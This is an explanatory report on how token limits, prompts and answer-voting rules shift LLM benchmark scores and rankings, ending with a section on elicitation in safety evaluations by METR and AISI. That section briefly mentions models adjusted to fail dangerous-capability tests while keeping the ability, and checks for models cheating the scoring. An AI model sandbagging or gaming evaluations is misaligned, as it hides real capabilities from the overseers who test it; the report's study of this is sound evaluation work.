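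With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% without reasoning and 17% with it. With 30%, it scored 47% and 7%. With a tenth of its usual tokens, Gemini 3 Flash scored 67% without reasoning and 17% with it. These percentages are all consistent with a set of 30 problems, the number in one year's two AIME papers, so DeepSeek presumably solved 16 problems when it scored 53% and 5 when it scored 17%.

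Su and colleagues conclude that incomplete reasoning "actively mislead[s]" models. They suggest that a half-finished argument leaves a model in an inconsistent state, so it invents an ending when it has to answer. But they describe no separate request for an answer after the cut. A response that stops halfway through a solution usually contains no answer, so it scores zero even if its reasoning was sound. DeepSeek's 17% may just be the share of problems that it solved in less than half the usual length. Showing that the reasoning misled the model would require counting wrong answers separately from missing ones.

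The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers set the limits separately for each type of prompt, so a limit of half the usual length allows a different number of tokens with reasoning than without it. The score of 53% on AIME without any working is also hard to reconcile with the 3% to 10% that DeepSeek, GPT-5.1 and Grok scored without reasoning on HMMT, another school mathematics contest. DeepSeek may have written some steps despite the prompt, or its training data may have included the AIME answers.

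A similar doubt applies to their finding about code. Limited to 30% of its usual tokens, Gemini scored 43% when it reasoned in code and 0% when it reasoned in comments. Su and colleagues think code keeps more of its meaning when it is cut off. However, they got the answers by running the programs, and a program that stops in the middle normally won't run, so the 43% probably comes from complete programs.

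Grok 4.1 doesn't fit the pattern. With step-by-step reasoning, it scored 83% when limited to 10% of its usual output length and 97% when limited to 70%. It may be able to shorten its reasoning far more than the other models can, or the limit may not have applied to its hidden reasoning. Either way, this is another reason not to treat "10% of the usual tokens" as the same condition for every model.

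### Asking for an answer after the cut

Forcing a model to answer makes it possible to tell missing answers from wrong ones. Lanham and colleagues had already done this in 2023 by cutting a model's reasoning short and asking for its answer.

In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut short the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on MATH-500 problems. They kept the first part of each chain of reasoning and added a sentence beginning "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer". With three quarters of the chain, the model still solved over 90% of the problems it had originally solved. With half the chain, it solved about 75% of them, and with one quarter, nearly 50%. It also solved some problems after a cut that it had originally got wrong. The team then used such shortened responses in training, and a smaller model's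 answers on olympiad problems became 46.3% shorter and 4.6% more accurate.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that half a chain is generally worse than none. They don't show how much the partial reasoning contributed, because the experiment had no condition without reasoning and the model might have solved some of the problems that way. Cutting every chain in half is also less severe than a fixed limit, which leaves short chains whole but removes most of each long one.

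In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice tests. They stopped the reasoning at fixed points and forced an answer from every response that had not finished.

| Reasoning allowed (tokens) | Correct | Cost, compared with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 22.2% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 38.3% |
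| 4,000 | 75.0% | 57.7% |
| No cut | 76.9% | 100% |

Accuracy rose at every step, and the first 500 tokens accounted for about half of the total gain. The effect of a cut depends on the test. With 1,500 tokens, accuracy fell by only a point on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but from 88.3% to 72.9% on GPQA Diamond.

Part of the rise comes from responses that finished on their own within the allowance. To isolate the effect of partial reasoning, Wang and colleagues gave it to another model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and compared that model's answers with the ones it produced from the question alone. After the first tenth of the reasoning, 10.2% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 7.4% from right to wrong. At the halfway point, the figures were 17.5% and 6.3%. Partial reasoning therefore helps more often than it misleads, though it misleads more often near the start, where the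 reasoning may still be exploratory.

The result also depends on which model produces the answer from the reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested Jev, a model that chooses among listed options without writing any text. Given 1,500 tokens of another model's reasoning, Jev was right 75.8% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the model that had done the reasoning. The gap remained when both saw the same final stretch of about 1,000 tokens. Jev scored 68.0% without any reasoning, so its lead doesn't come entirely from reading the reasoning better. Still, when a forced answer is wrong, the reasoning may have contained enough information for a right one.

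Forced answers look somewhat better on multiple-choice questions than they would on AIME, where a guess is almost always wrong. The table therefore doesn't show how DeepSeek's AIME responses would have scored if Su and colleagues had asked for an answer after each cut.

In one experiment in *The Coupling Tax*, Qwen3-8B had 256 tokens for reasoning on GSM8K, then up to 256 more to answer in non-thinking mode, and scored 67.6%. In non-thinking mode alone, with 256 tokens, it scored 87.0%. The two stages together averaged 263 tokens, and the reasoning took up about 255 of them. The model must therefore have written only about eight tokens in the second stage, enough to state a number but not to finish the calculation. Without the earlier reasoning, it wrote out a whole solution of about 147 tokens. The unfinished reasoning seems to have lowered accuracy by prompting the model to answer at once,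 rather than by misleading it.

One run in the same set of experiments was supposed to reserve half of a 512-token limit for the answer. It scored 56.0%, the same as an ordinary run, and the paper concludes that the problem at short limits is poor reasoning rather than a missing answer. But the reserve probably never took effect, because the two runs also had the same average length, 460 tokens, and the same share of cut-off responses. A working reserve would have stopped nearly every chain of reasoning at 256 tokens, which would almost certainly have changed the average length.

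### Responses stuck in a loop

Many cut-off responses are stuck repeating themselves, not on their way to an answer as this report has assumed so far. In *SEER* (2025, revised 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on three sets of programming problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Out of about 14,400 responses, 3,298 hit the limit, and 2,848 of those (86.4%) were loops. They counted a response as a loop if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. They also read through the remaining cases and found that some repeated themselves less exactly.

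A higher limit would let few of these looping responses finish. Most would keep repeating themselves, and the customer would pay for the extra text. A model might occasionally break out of a loop, but nobody tested how often that would happen. The loops mostly arose on hard problems, since about 90% of the cut-off responses came from LiveCodeBench, the most difficult of the three sets. The share of LiveCodeBench responses cut off ranged from 8.8% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 52.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

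The share of cut-off responses that are stuck in loops depends heavily on how tight the limit is. When Qwen3-8B hit a 512-token limit on GSM8K, it usually just needed more tokens, since more than nine in ten of its responses finished within 2,048. On coding problems with a 16,384-token limit, most responses that were going to finish had done so, and the ones cut off were mostly stuck in loops. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* found the same pattern with a limit four times as high. A tester should therefore read a few of the cut-off responses before raising a limit that is already generous.

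A response that reaches the output limit may still contain a correct answer. Qwen3.5-397B reached the limit on 19 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, but got only seven problems wrong. If both counts come from the same run, at least 12 of the cut-off responses included a program that passed the tests.

With a generous output limit, reasoning can improve accuracy considerably even when many responses are cut off. Qwen3-8B solved 61.6% of LiveCodeBench problems in thinking mode and 40.6% in non-thinking mode, although 31.2% of its thinking-mode responses hit the limit. On HumanEval, where short answers already did well, the gain was only about four points.

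### Cutting reasoning off or training it to be shorter

A tester who wants short responses can impose a low output limit or train the model to reason more briefly, as with Huang and colleagues' models. Asking for brevity in the prompt is cheaper than training, but it shortened reasoning by as little as 0.2% and as much as 50.5%, depending on the model and test.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* compares setting a low output limit on Qwen3-4B with training the model. The training used about 40,000 mathematics problems. Two methods rewarded correct answers and, once a response grew too long, discouraged passages the model had written with low confidence. One discouraged these passages by changing the reward, and the other by changing a term that normally keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

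| Qwen3-4B | Output limit (tokens) | Average length (tokens) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8,192 | 6,132 | 62.4% |
| Original model, low limit | 2,048 | 2,018 | 31.9% |
| Trained by changing the reward | 8,192 | 2,026 | 62.3% |
| Trained by changing the other term | 8,192 | 1,886 | 61.0% |

At about the same average length, the trained versions scored around 30 points more than the original under the low limit. An example from a larger model, Qwen3-8B, shows the repeated checking that training removed. An AIME problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). One factor gives 51 pairs and the other gives 67, but both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The trained model reached this answer in 1,897 tokens. The original found the same solutions but kept rechecking them, and it had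 written only the "11" of "117" when it hit the limit of 8,192 tokens.

The paper calls the token budgets matched, but only the average output lengths matched. The trained models ran with a limit of 8,192 tokens, so they could write more on hard problems and less on easy ones. On AIME, both averaged more than 2,048 tokens, which the low limit would not have allowed. A fair test of the two approaches would also run the trained models under the low limit. They would probably still score much higher, but by less than 30 points.

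The original model's 62.4% also understates its full ability. On AIME, its responses averaged 7,683 tokens with a limit of 8,192, so many must have hit that limit too. The trained versions matched a score that truncation had already lowered, so the comparison can't show whether shorter reasoning would reduce accuracy relative to a model with enough room to finish its answers. Training did reduce accuracy in smaller models. The reward method lowered Qwen3-0.6B from 40.7% to 36.3%, and both methods lowered the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by more than three points.

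The method used to shorten the training material also matters. Huang and colleagues tested TokenSkip, which trains a model on its own reasoning after deleting the less important tokens. On MathQA-Python, where the model writes programs to solve mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 63.7% to below 2%. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* describes a similar failure after training on shortened reasoning, and attributes it to the loss of steps that later steps depended on.

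Huang and colleagues' own method leaves each chain of reasoning whole. The model attempts each problem three times, and the researchers keep the shortest attempt that is correct and free of loops, then discard any that are still unusually long. Training on the rest raised accuracy on MathQA-Python to 74.9% and cut the average reasoning from 1,456 tokens to 877. Almost all of the accuracy gain came from the extra training, since training on the model's attempts without choosing the short ones gave 74.6%. Choosing the short ones shortened the average by a further 300 tokens.

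## How prompts and output limits change model rankings

Qwen3-8B did better with thinking off under a tight output limit and better with thinking on under a generous one. Output limits can also reverse the ranking of models from different companies, and so can prompts. In a well-known case from December 2023, Google compared Gemini Ultra, the largest of its newly announced Gemini models, with OpenAI's GPT-4.

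### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU, making it the first model to pass the 89.8% that the test's creators give for human experts. The previous record was GPT-4's 86.4%. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), includes results for both models under four methods.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 |
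| One greedy answer, no written steps | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 |
| Majority vote over 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 |
| Vote over 32 chains, with a fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra |

For a greedy answer, the model always picks the most likely token. The 32 chains use the usual random sampling, so they can reach different answers.

The method in the last row works as follows:

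1. The model writes 32 chains of thought for the question, each ending in an answer.
2. A program finds the most common answer and the share of chains that gave it.
3. If that share is above a threshold, the most common answer counts.
4. If not, the program ignores all 32 chains and uses the greedy answer, which the model gives without written steps.

Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 24 of 32 chains choose B, the agreement is 75% and the answer is B. If 13 choose C, 10 choose A and nine choose D, the agreement is 41%, so the program uses the greedy answer instead. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using questions reserved for that purpose. Its researchers expected sampled reasoning to do more harm than good when a model was clearly inconsistent.

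The fallback accounts for Gemini Ultra's whole lead. If s is the share of questions that fall below the threshold, the gain over plain voting is

s × (greedy accuracy − voting accuracy on those questions) = 5 points,

and the gain over greedy answers is

(1 − s) × (voting accuracy − greedy accuracy on the other questions) = 6 points.

If a quarter of the questions fell below the threshold, the greedy answer must have been 20 points more accurate than the vote on those questions and 8 points less accurate on the rest. For GPT-4, the fallback gave no gain over plain voting, either because few questions fell below the threshold or because greedy answers and votes were about equally accurate on those that did.

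### Criticism of the headline comparison

Google's launch post compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.04%, which used 32 chains of thought with a fallback, to GPT-4's score of 86.4%, which used five examples. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It’s Better Than GPT-4?* called this comparison flawed, and relayed a reply from Google's Jeff Dean that the technical report compares the models under the same method. The Decoder found Google's message "somewhat misleading" because Gemini Ultra did worse than GPT-4 with the usual prompt.

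Mixing the methods distorted the comparison slightly, widening the lead from 2.75 points to 3.64. It was more serious to omit that GPT-4 led by 2.7 points with five examples, the standard way to run this test.

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, responded a week later with a more elaborate prompt for GPT-4. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports that Medprompt, a method developed for medical questions, raised GPT-4's MMLU score to 89.1% with five calls to the model per question and 89.56% with 20. A version that also used simpler prompts and combined the results according to the model's confidence reached 90.10%. That put GPT-4 ahead by 0.06 points, or about eight of the test's roughly 14,000 questions.

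In *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*, Interconnects objected that Microsoft could not try the new prompt on Gemini Ultra because it had no access to the model. The post also criticized Google for the same fault, but that objection is weaker because Google had applied its own voting rule to GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. Outsiders could not check either company's record result at the time, because Google had not yet released Gemini Ultra and Microsoft's best method needed confidence scores that OpenAI did not yet make public.

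The order changed on other tests too. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Google reported 53.2% for Gemini Ultra and 52.9% for GPT-4, both with four examples in the prompt. Microsoft reported 68.42% for GPT-4 with no examples. On HumanEval, Gemini Ultra scored 74.4%, above the 67.0% that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 but below the 87.8% that Microsoft measured for it. Some of GPT-4's gains may come from a newer version of the model rather than a better prompt.

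### Testing each model at its best

Giving two models the same prompt can still be unfair, because the prompt may happen to suit one better than the other. If a capability is something a model can do under some reasonable set-up, the best score anyone has obtained is better evidence of it than a score from an arbitrary shared prompt. On this view, Google was right to publish 90.04%, and the proper comparison was with the best score GPT-4 could reach.

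A model's best known score depends on how hard people have searched for a good way to prompt it. GPT-4's was 87.29% after Google's search and 90.10% after Microsoft's. Companies have an incentive to search longer on behalf of their own models. Trying many prompts on the test questions and keeping the best one can also inflate a score by chance. Google guarded against this by choosing its thresholds on separate questions.

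Google's method also costs more, because it needs 32 chains and sometimes a greedy answer for every question. Someone who asks a chat model one question gets one response, so the first two rows of the table are more informative for them than the last. Microsoft also recommends starting with simple prompts as a baseline before adding more expensive methods. A comparison of two models therefore needs each model's score with the same simple prompt, and then its best score after similar effort and at a similar cost.

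Results for Gemini Pro, the next size down, differed widely between testers. In Google's tests, its MMLU score rose from 71.8% with five examples to 79.13% with eight chains and the fallback. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University retested it, the score fell from 64.1% with five examples to 60.6% with chain-of-thought prompting, according to The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT says study*. Voting among Google's eight chains probably explains part of the difference. Gemini Pro also declined to answer some questions, perhaps because of Google's safety filters, and the researchers counted those as wrong.

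### What voting adds to newer models

Voting over several chains, also called self-consistency, corrects errors only if the wrong answers differ. Suppose three of eight responses are right. If the five wrong ones give four different answers, the right answer wins the vote. If four of the five agree, the wrong answer wins by four votes to three.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this agreement among errors as the chance that two wrong responses to the same question, picked at random, give the same answer. If n responses are wrong and nₐ of them give the answer a, that chance is

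C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1),

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. In the example above, C is 0.1 when the errors scatter and 0.6 when four of them agree. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, C averaged 0.38 with thinking off and 0.51 with thinking on, and it rose with thinking in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five tests.

| Model on MATH-500 | One response | Vote over eight | Gain (points) |
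|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.2% | 88.0% | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90.2% | 92.0% | 1.8 |

Voting removed just under a third of Qwen3-8B's errors whether thinking was on or off. It raised accuracy three times as much with thinking off because the model made far more errors in that mode.

The second and third rows change places. Google's Gemma-3-12B was slightly ahead of non-thinking Qwen3-8B with one response per question and slightly behind with eight. The margins are only four and seven problems out of 500, so either could be due to chance, but the models' order on a leaderboard would still change.

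Althoubi tested voting methods that gave more weight to responses that seemed more confident. In 280 combinations of method, model and test, weighted voting never beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin. The methods did not include Google's fallback.

### Four models under seven output limits

In a later study, *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave every model the same prompt and changed only the output limit. They ran four open models on 2,017 questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, with limits of 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, for a total of 56,476 runs. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and then an answer in a set format, and a response that hit the limit before answering counted as wrong.

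| Test | Limit (tokens) | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen-3 32B, 80.2% |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 67.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% |
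| GPQA Diamond | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% |

The LLaMA models write fairly short solutions, while GPT-OSS and Qwen-3 reason at length, so tight output limits favour the LLaMA models. On GSM8K, Qwen-3 32B's accuracy rose from 7.7% with a 256-token limit to 91.5% with a 4,096-token limit. LLaMA-3.3 70B reached 76.4% with 512 tokens and gained only about one more point at higher limits.

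Ranking first under a tight output limit can mean very little. On GPQA Diamond with a 512-token limit, the smallest model led with 21.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It presumably led because it finished more often, not because it knew more science. At 4,096 tokens, the leads on GPQA Diamond (two questions out of 198) and MATH-500 are not statistically significant. The evidence for a reversal on GSM8K is much stronger, because the leads at both 256 and 4,096 tokens are significant.

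Even there, the output limit may not be the only cause. LLaMA-3.3 70B never scored above 77.6% on GSM8K in this study, although it scored 88.6% in Lee and colleagues' tests when they asked for only the final answer. The scoring program looked for a number after four hash signs, and LLaMA may often have left out the hash signs.

The study also contains 1,193 pairs of finished runs in which a model was right under a lower limit and wrong under a higher one. Guedes de Souza and Panisson attribute these to overthinking. That explanation is doubtful, because the prompt didn't tell the model its limit and the researchers had turned off random token choice. A response that ended naturally within 512 tokens should have come out the same with a limit of 4,096. Differences between servers are a more likely cause. LLaMA-3 8B on GSM8K accounts for 550 of the pairs, and three companies' services ran that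 model.

### Three ways to score cut-off answers

Guedes de Souza and Panisson scored every run in three ways, each with its own bias. In an invented example, Model A writes short answers and finishes all 100 questions, while Model B reasons at length and finishes 70.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, cut-off answers wrong | 70 of 100 (70%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |
| Questions that the model itself finished | 70 of 100 (70%) | 66 of 70 (94%) |
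| Questions that both models finished | 60 of 70 (86%) | 66 of 70 (94%) |

Counting every question understates how well a model that writes long responses could do with a higher output limit, while counting only the questions it finished makes its score too high. Leaving out unfinished questions also means the models are compared on different sets of questions. On GPQA Diamond, a 4,096-token limit cut off 59.7% of Qwen-3 32B's responses and 0.5% of LLaMA-3.3 70B's, so counting only finished responses scores Qwen-3 on about 80 questions and LLaMA on 197.

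The last rule scores every model on the same questions, but which questions remain depends largely on the wordiest model. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, only 71 of the 198 GPQA questions remained. GPT-OSS 20B scored 85.9% on them, against 51.0% on the full set, so they were easier than the full set. At lower limits the common set can shrink to almost nothing, and the researchers treat any result from fewer than 30 questions as unreliable.

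None of the rules shows which model would score higher without an output limit. Model B could get anywhere from none to all of its 30 unfinished questions right, so its final score could be between 66% and 96%.

On MATH-500 with a 4,096-token output limit, the top-ranked model depends on which problems are counted. GPT-OSS 20B scored highest across all 500 problems, with about 71%, while Qwen-3 32B scored highest on the problems that all four models finished, with 86.7%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that GPT-OSS led because it finished more often, not because it reasoned better, and they regard both measures as legitimate.

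Althoubi's results suggest how much accuracy Qwen lost to the output limit. With thinking on and a limit of 32,768 tokens, Qwen3-32B scored 95.8% on MATH-500 with a single response, and its responses averaged 4,376 tokens. The highest limit in the four-model study was shorter than that average. A developer limited to 4,096 tokens should still prefer GPT-OSS, but the result isn't evidence that GPT-OSS is better at mathematics.

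### A limit that fits one test and not another

A limit of 32,768 tokens is eight times as high as one of 4,096, and it was ample for MATH-500. Althoubi ran each question eight times with that limit and published the share of responses that reached it.

| Model | MATH-500, cut off | GPQA Diamond, cut off | AIME, cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 0.55% | 1.26% | 11.39% |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 0.30% | 0.57% | 10.28% |
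| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.55% | 0.19% | 9.17% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.37% | 0.19% | 7.92% |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 0.88% | 2.34% | 6.81% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.28% |

(The Olmo models are open reasoning models from the Allen Institute for AI.)

Qwen3-8B's thinking responses averaged 5,251 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,058 on AIME. The output limit was about six times the average length on MATH-500 but only about twice the average on AIME.

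Pooling the five tests would hide this. Overall, the limit cut off about 1.8% of Olmo-3-Think-7B's responses, a rate most readers would ignore. MATH-500 supplies 500 of the 1,171 questions and AIME only 90, so the pooled figure mostly reflects MATH-500, where the limit hardly mattered.

Some of the cut-off responses were probably loops. Non-thinking Qwen3-8B averaged 1,922 tokens on GPQA Diamond, yet 2.34% of its responses ran to 32,768.

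Some responses finish but contain no usable answer. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma-3-12B gave a calculated value instead of an option letter 7% of the time, and the scoring program marked those responses wrong. Its accuracy was 35.9% with those responses included and 38.6% with them excluded. The output limit cut off almost none of its responses on this test, so the problem would not have been visible from the cut-off rate alone.

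### What a published score has to include

Althoubi recommends printing the share of answered questions beside every accuracy figure, and the token limit and cut-off rate for each test separately. Guedes de Souza and Panisson want accuracy at several limits, so that readers can find the one closest to their own. Together with the Gemini dispute, this suggests that a score is comparable with another only if the tester states:

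- the exact version of the model, its reasoning setting and the full prompt, including any examples
- the number of responses per question, the rule for combining them, and the questions used to tune that rule
- the output limit, whether hidden reasoning counts towards it, and the average number of tokens used
- the share of responses cut off and the share with no readable answer, for each model on each test
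- the answer-extraction rule and the treatment of missing answers.

Reports of model scores need to describe the prompting method in detail, because a short label can be misread. Google called its voting method "CoT@32", and Interconnects misread this as 32 examples in the prompt. Such details also matter for longer tasks, where the total budget can reach millions of tokens.

The output limit could have decided the ranking of two models if the share of missing answers is larger than the gap between their scores. On AIME, Olmo-3-Think-32B scored 77.5% and Qwen3-32B 76.3% in thinking mode, with no answer in 7.9% and 6.0% of responses. If every missing answer had been right, the scores would have been 85.4% and 82.2%. Olmo's lead of just over one point is much smaller than either share of missing answers, so the results don't show which model would rank first with a higher limit.

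## Token budgets in safety evaluations

Governments and AI companies test models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. A low score on these safety evaluations supports a claim of safety only if the testers gave the model a fair chance to succeed. Failing to give it that chance is called under-elicitation. A tight token limit can make a dangerous model look harmless, which does more harm than putting the wrong model at the top of a leaderboard.

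The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed the records of its tests of nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, run ten times each. In about 30% of its attempts, one model did little except repeat variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", often submitting this as its answer. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had not attempted. An attacker who got around the refusals might have found that it could. Several other models gave up partway through, stopped using their tools and asked the user for help.

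### METR's 2024 guidelines

METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, published early guidelines on elicitation in 2024. It gives three reasons for testing more than a model's everyday performance. People may retrain or adapt the model, especially if someone steals it or the developer releases it openly. Users of a popular model will try prompts and tools that the testers didn't think of. A developer could also adjust a model to fail a test's particular tasks while it keeps most of the underlying ability.

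At a minimum, METR wants the model to be able to reason in a chain of thought, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Testers improve this set-up on practice tasks, run the real test, then sort the remaining failures by whether more effort would fix them.

| Type of failure | Example involving tokens | What the tester does |
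|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model gives up with plenty of tokens left | Fixes it and runs the task again, or counts the run as a success |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it as spurious, or tries to fix it on the practice tasks and accepts what remains |
| Real | The model misjudges how many tokens an approach needs, sometimes too high and sometimes too low | Tries to fix it on the practice tasks and accepts what remains |

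A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks, whereas in a trade-off the easy fix for one kind of task may cause problems on another. For example, telling a model to check its work less would save tokens on long tasks but miss errors on others.

By this standard, the models failed spuriously when they abandoned large Tower of Hanoi puzzles with most of their tokens unused. Counting those runs as successes would overstate what the models could do, because nobody knows whether they would have finished. Rerunning the puzzles after fixing the problem is the better of METR's options if the tester has the resources.

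METR also proposes when testers may stop improving the set-up. They must have dealt with all the spurious failures they found on the practice tasks and every other major type of failure, or at least the five most important if new types keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to prove them wrong. METR described all this as informed guesswork, since it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

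### What METR does now

METR now reports time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a process close to the guidelines. Testers first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps), and fix spurious failures. They then run each task in a larger set six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs, under token and time limits. Afterwards they check whether the model cheated the scoring and whether it had enough tokens.

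Some readers suspected that METR's scaffolds limited models' performance, because companies had put far more work into commercial coding tools. METR (2026) tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. Neither tool appeared to give its model a longer time horizon than METR's default scaffolds did, suggesting that more elaborate elicitation doesn't always raise a score.

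The tasks can also limit the measurement. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Task budgets and response limits

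In tests like these, a model writes many responses, running commands and reading the results in between. It has a token budget for the whole task and a limit on each response, and raising one doesn't relax the other. AISI's study of refusals allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt but only 4,096 tokens of reasoning per message. The scaffold also left earlier reasoning out of later requests, so if the limit cut off the model's reasoning, the model lost whatever it had not written in its visible message.

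The two limits often count different things as well. AISI's later task budgets include everything the model reads, not only what it writes, and with each new request it usually reads the conversation again. Suppose that a model makes 100 requests, and that each adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The final text is only 100,000 tokens long, but the total the model has processed is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens.

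A budget of several million tokens can therefore be less generous than it sounds.

### AISI's experiments with larger budgets

AISI's most detailed study of token budgets is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to during training. The study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks. It tested six models, three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For the other two benchmarks, both in cybersecurity, it used earlier results from ten models on one and five on the other.

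The researchers changed three things:

- They raised the budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main tests, and up to 100 million in cybersecurity.
- When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary, so that it could keep working beyond its context window.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts on the main tests, it learned whether each answer was right.

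The limit on reasoning in a single response stayed at 16,000 tokens in the main tests. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level testers usually allow. The last column, calculated from the others, divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
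| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Relative to the increase in token budget, the gain on TerminalBench was larger than the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. It looks small only because the budget rose by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because that test had only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

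AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post from July 2026, gives larger figures for the gains, about 25% on the two software tests from 1 to 10 million tokens and about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam up to 5 million. It doesn't state whether these are percentage points. The 22% can hardly be, because the whole rise from 64,000 tokens averaged only 11.9 points in the paper, so the 25% is probably relative too. The six models averaged 65.7% on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, so a relative gain of 25% would be a rise of about 13 points, from roughly 53%.

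The post also reports that TerminalBench scores kept rising at a budget of 10 million tokens, which it describes as ten times what public evaluations typically report. That budget is about ten times the low end of the usual range, about 930,000 tokens, but only 1.4 times the high end.

In cybersecurity, AISI and the company Irregular had already found that models sometimes succeed only very late in an attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks, which would be about six in a set of 71, only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The testers warn that they made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, so repeating the tests might give a somewhat different figure. On a longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million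 tokens.

### Credit for repeated answers

Some of the improvement in AISI's main tests came from letting models answer more than once. On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it.

An attempt counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model had no feedback and later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most of the tests. Accepting any correct submission makes sense when success is obvious, as it often is in programming and cybersecurity. It is harder to defend for exam questions, because a user without the answers couldn't tell which submission to trust.

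The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 41.7% to 60.6% with the shorter attempts. On FrontierMath it rose by only 2.8 points, and the three newest models did worse, probably because each short attempt had too few tokens to finish a hard problem.

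### Why newer models gain more

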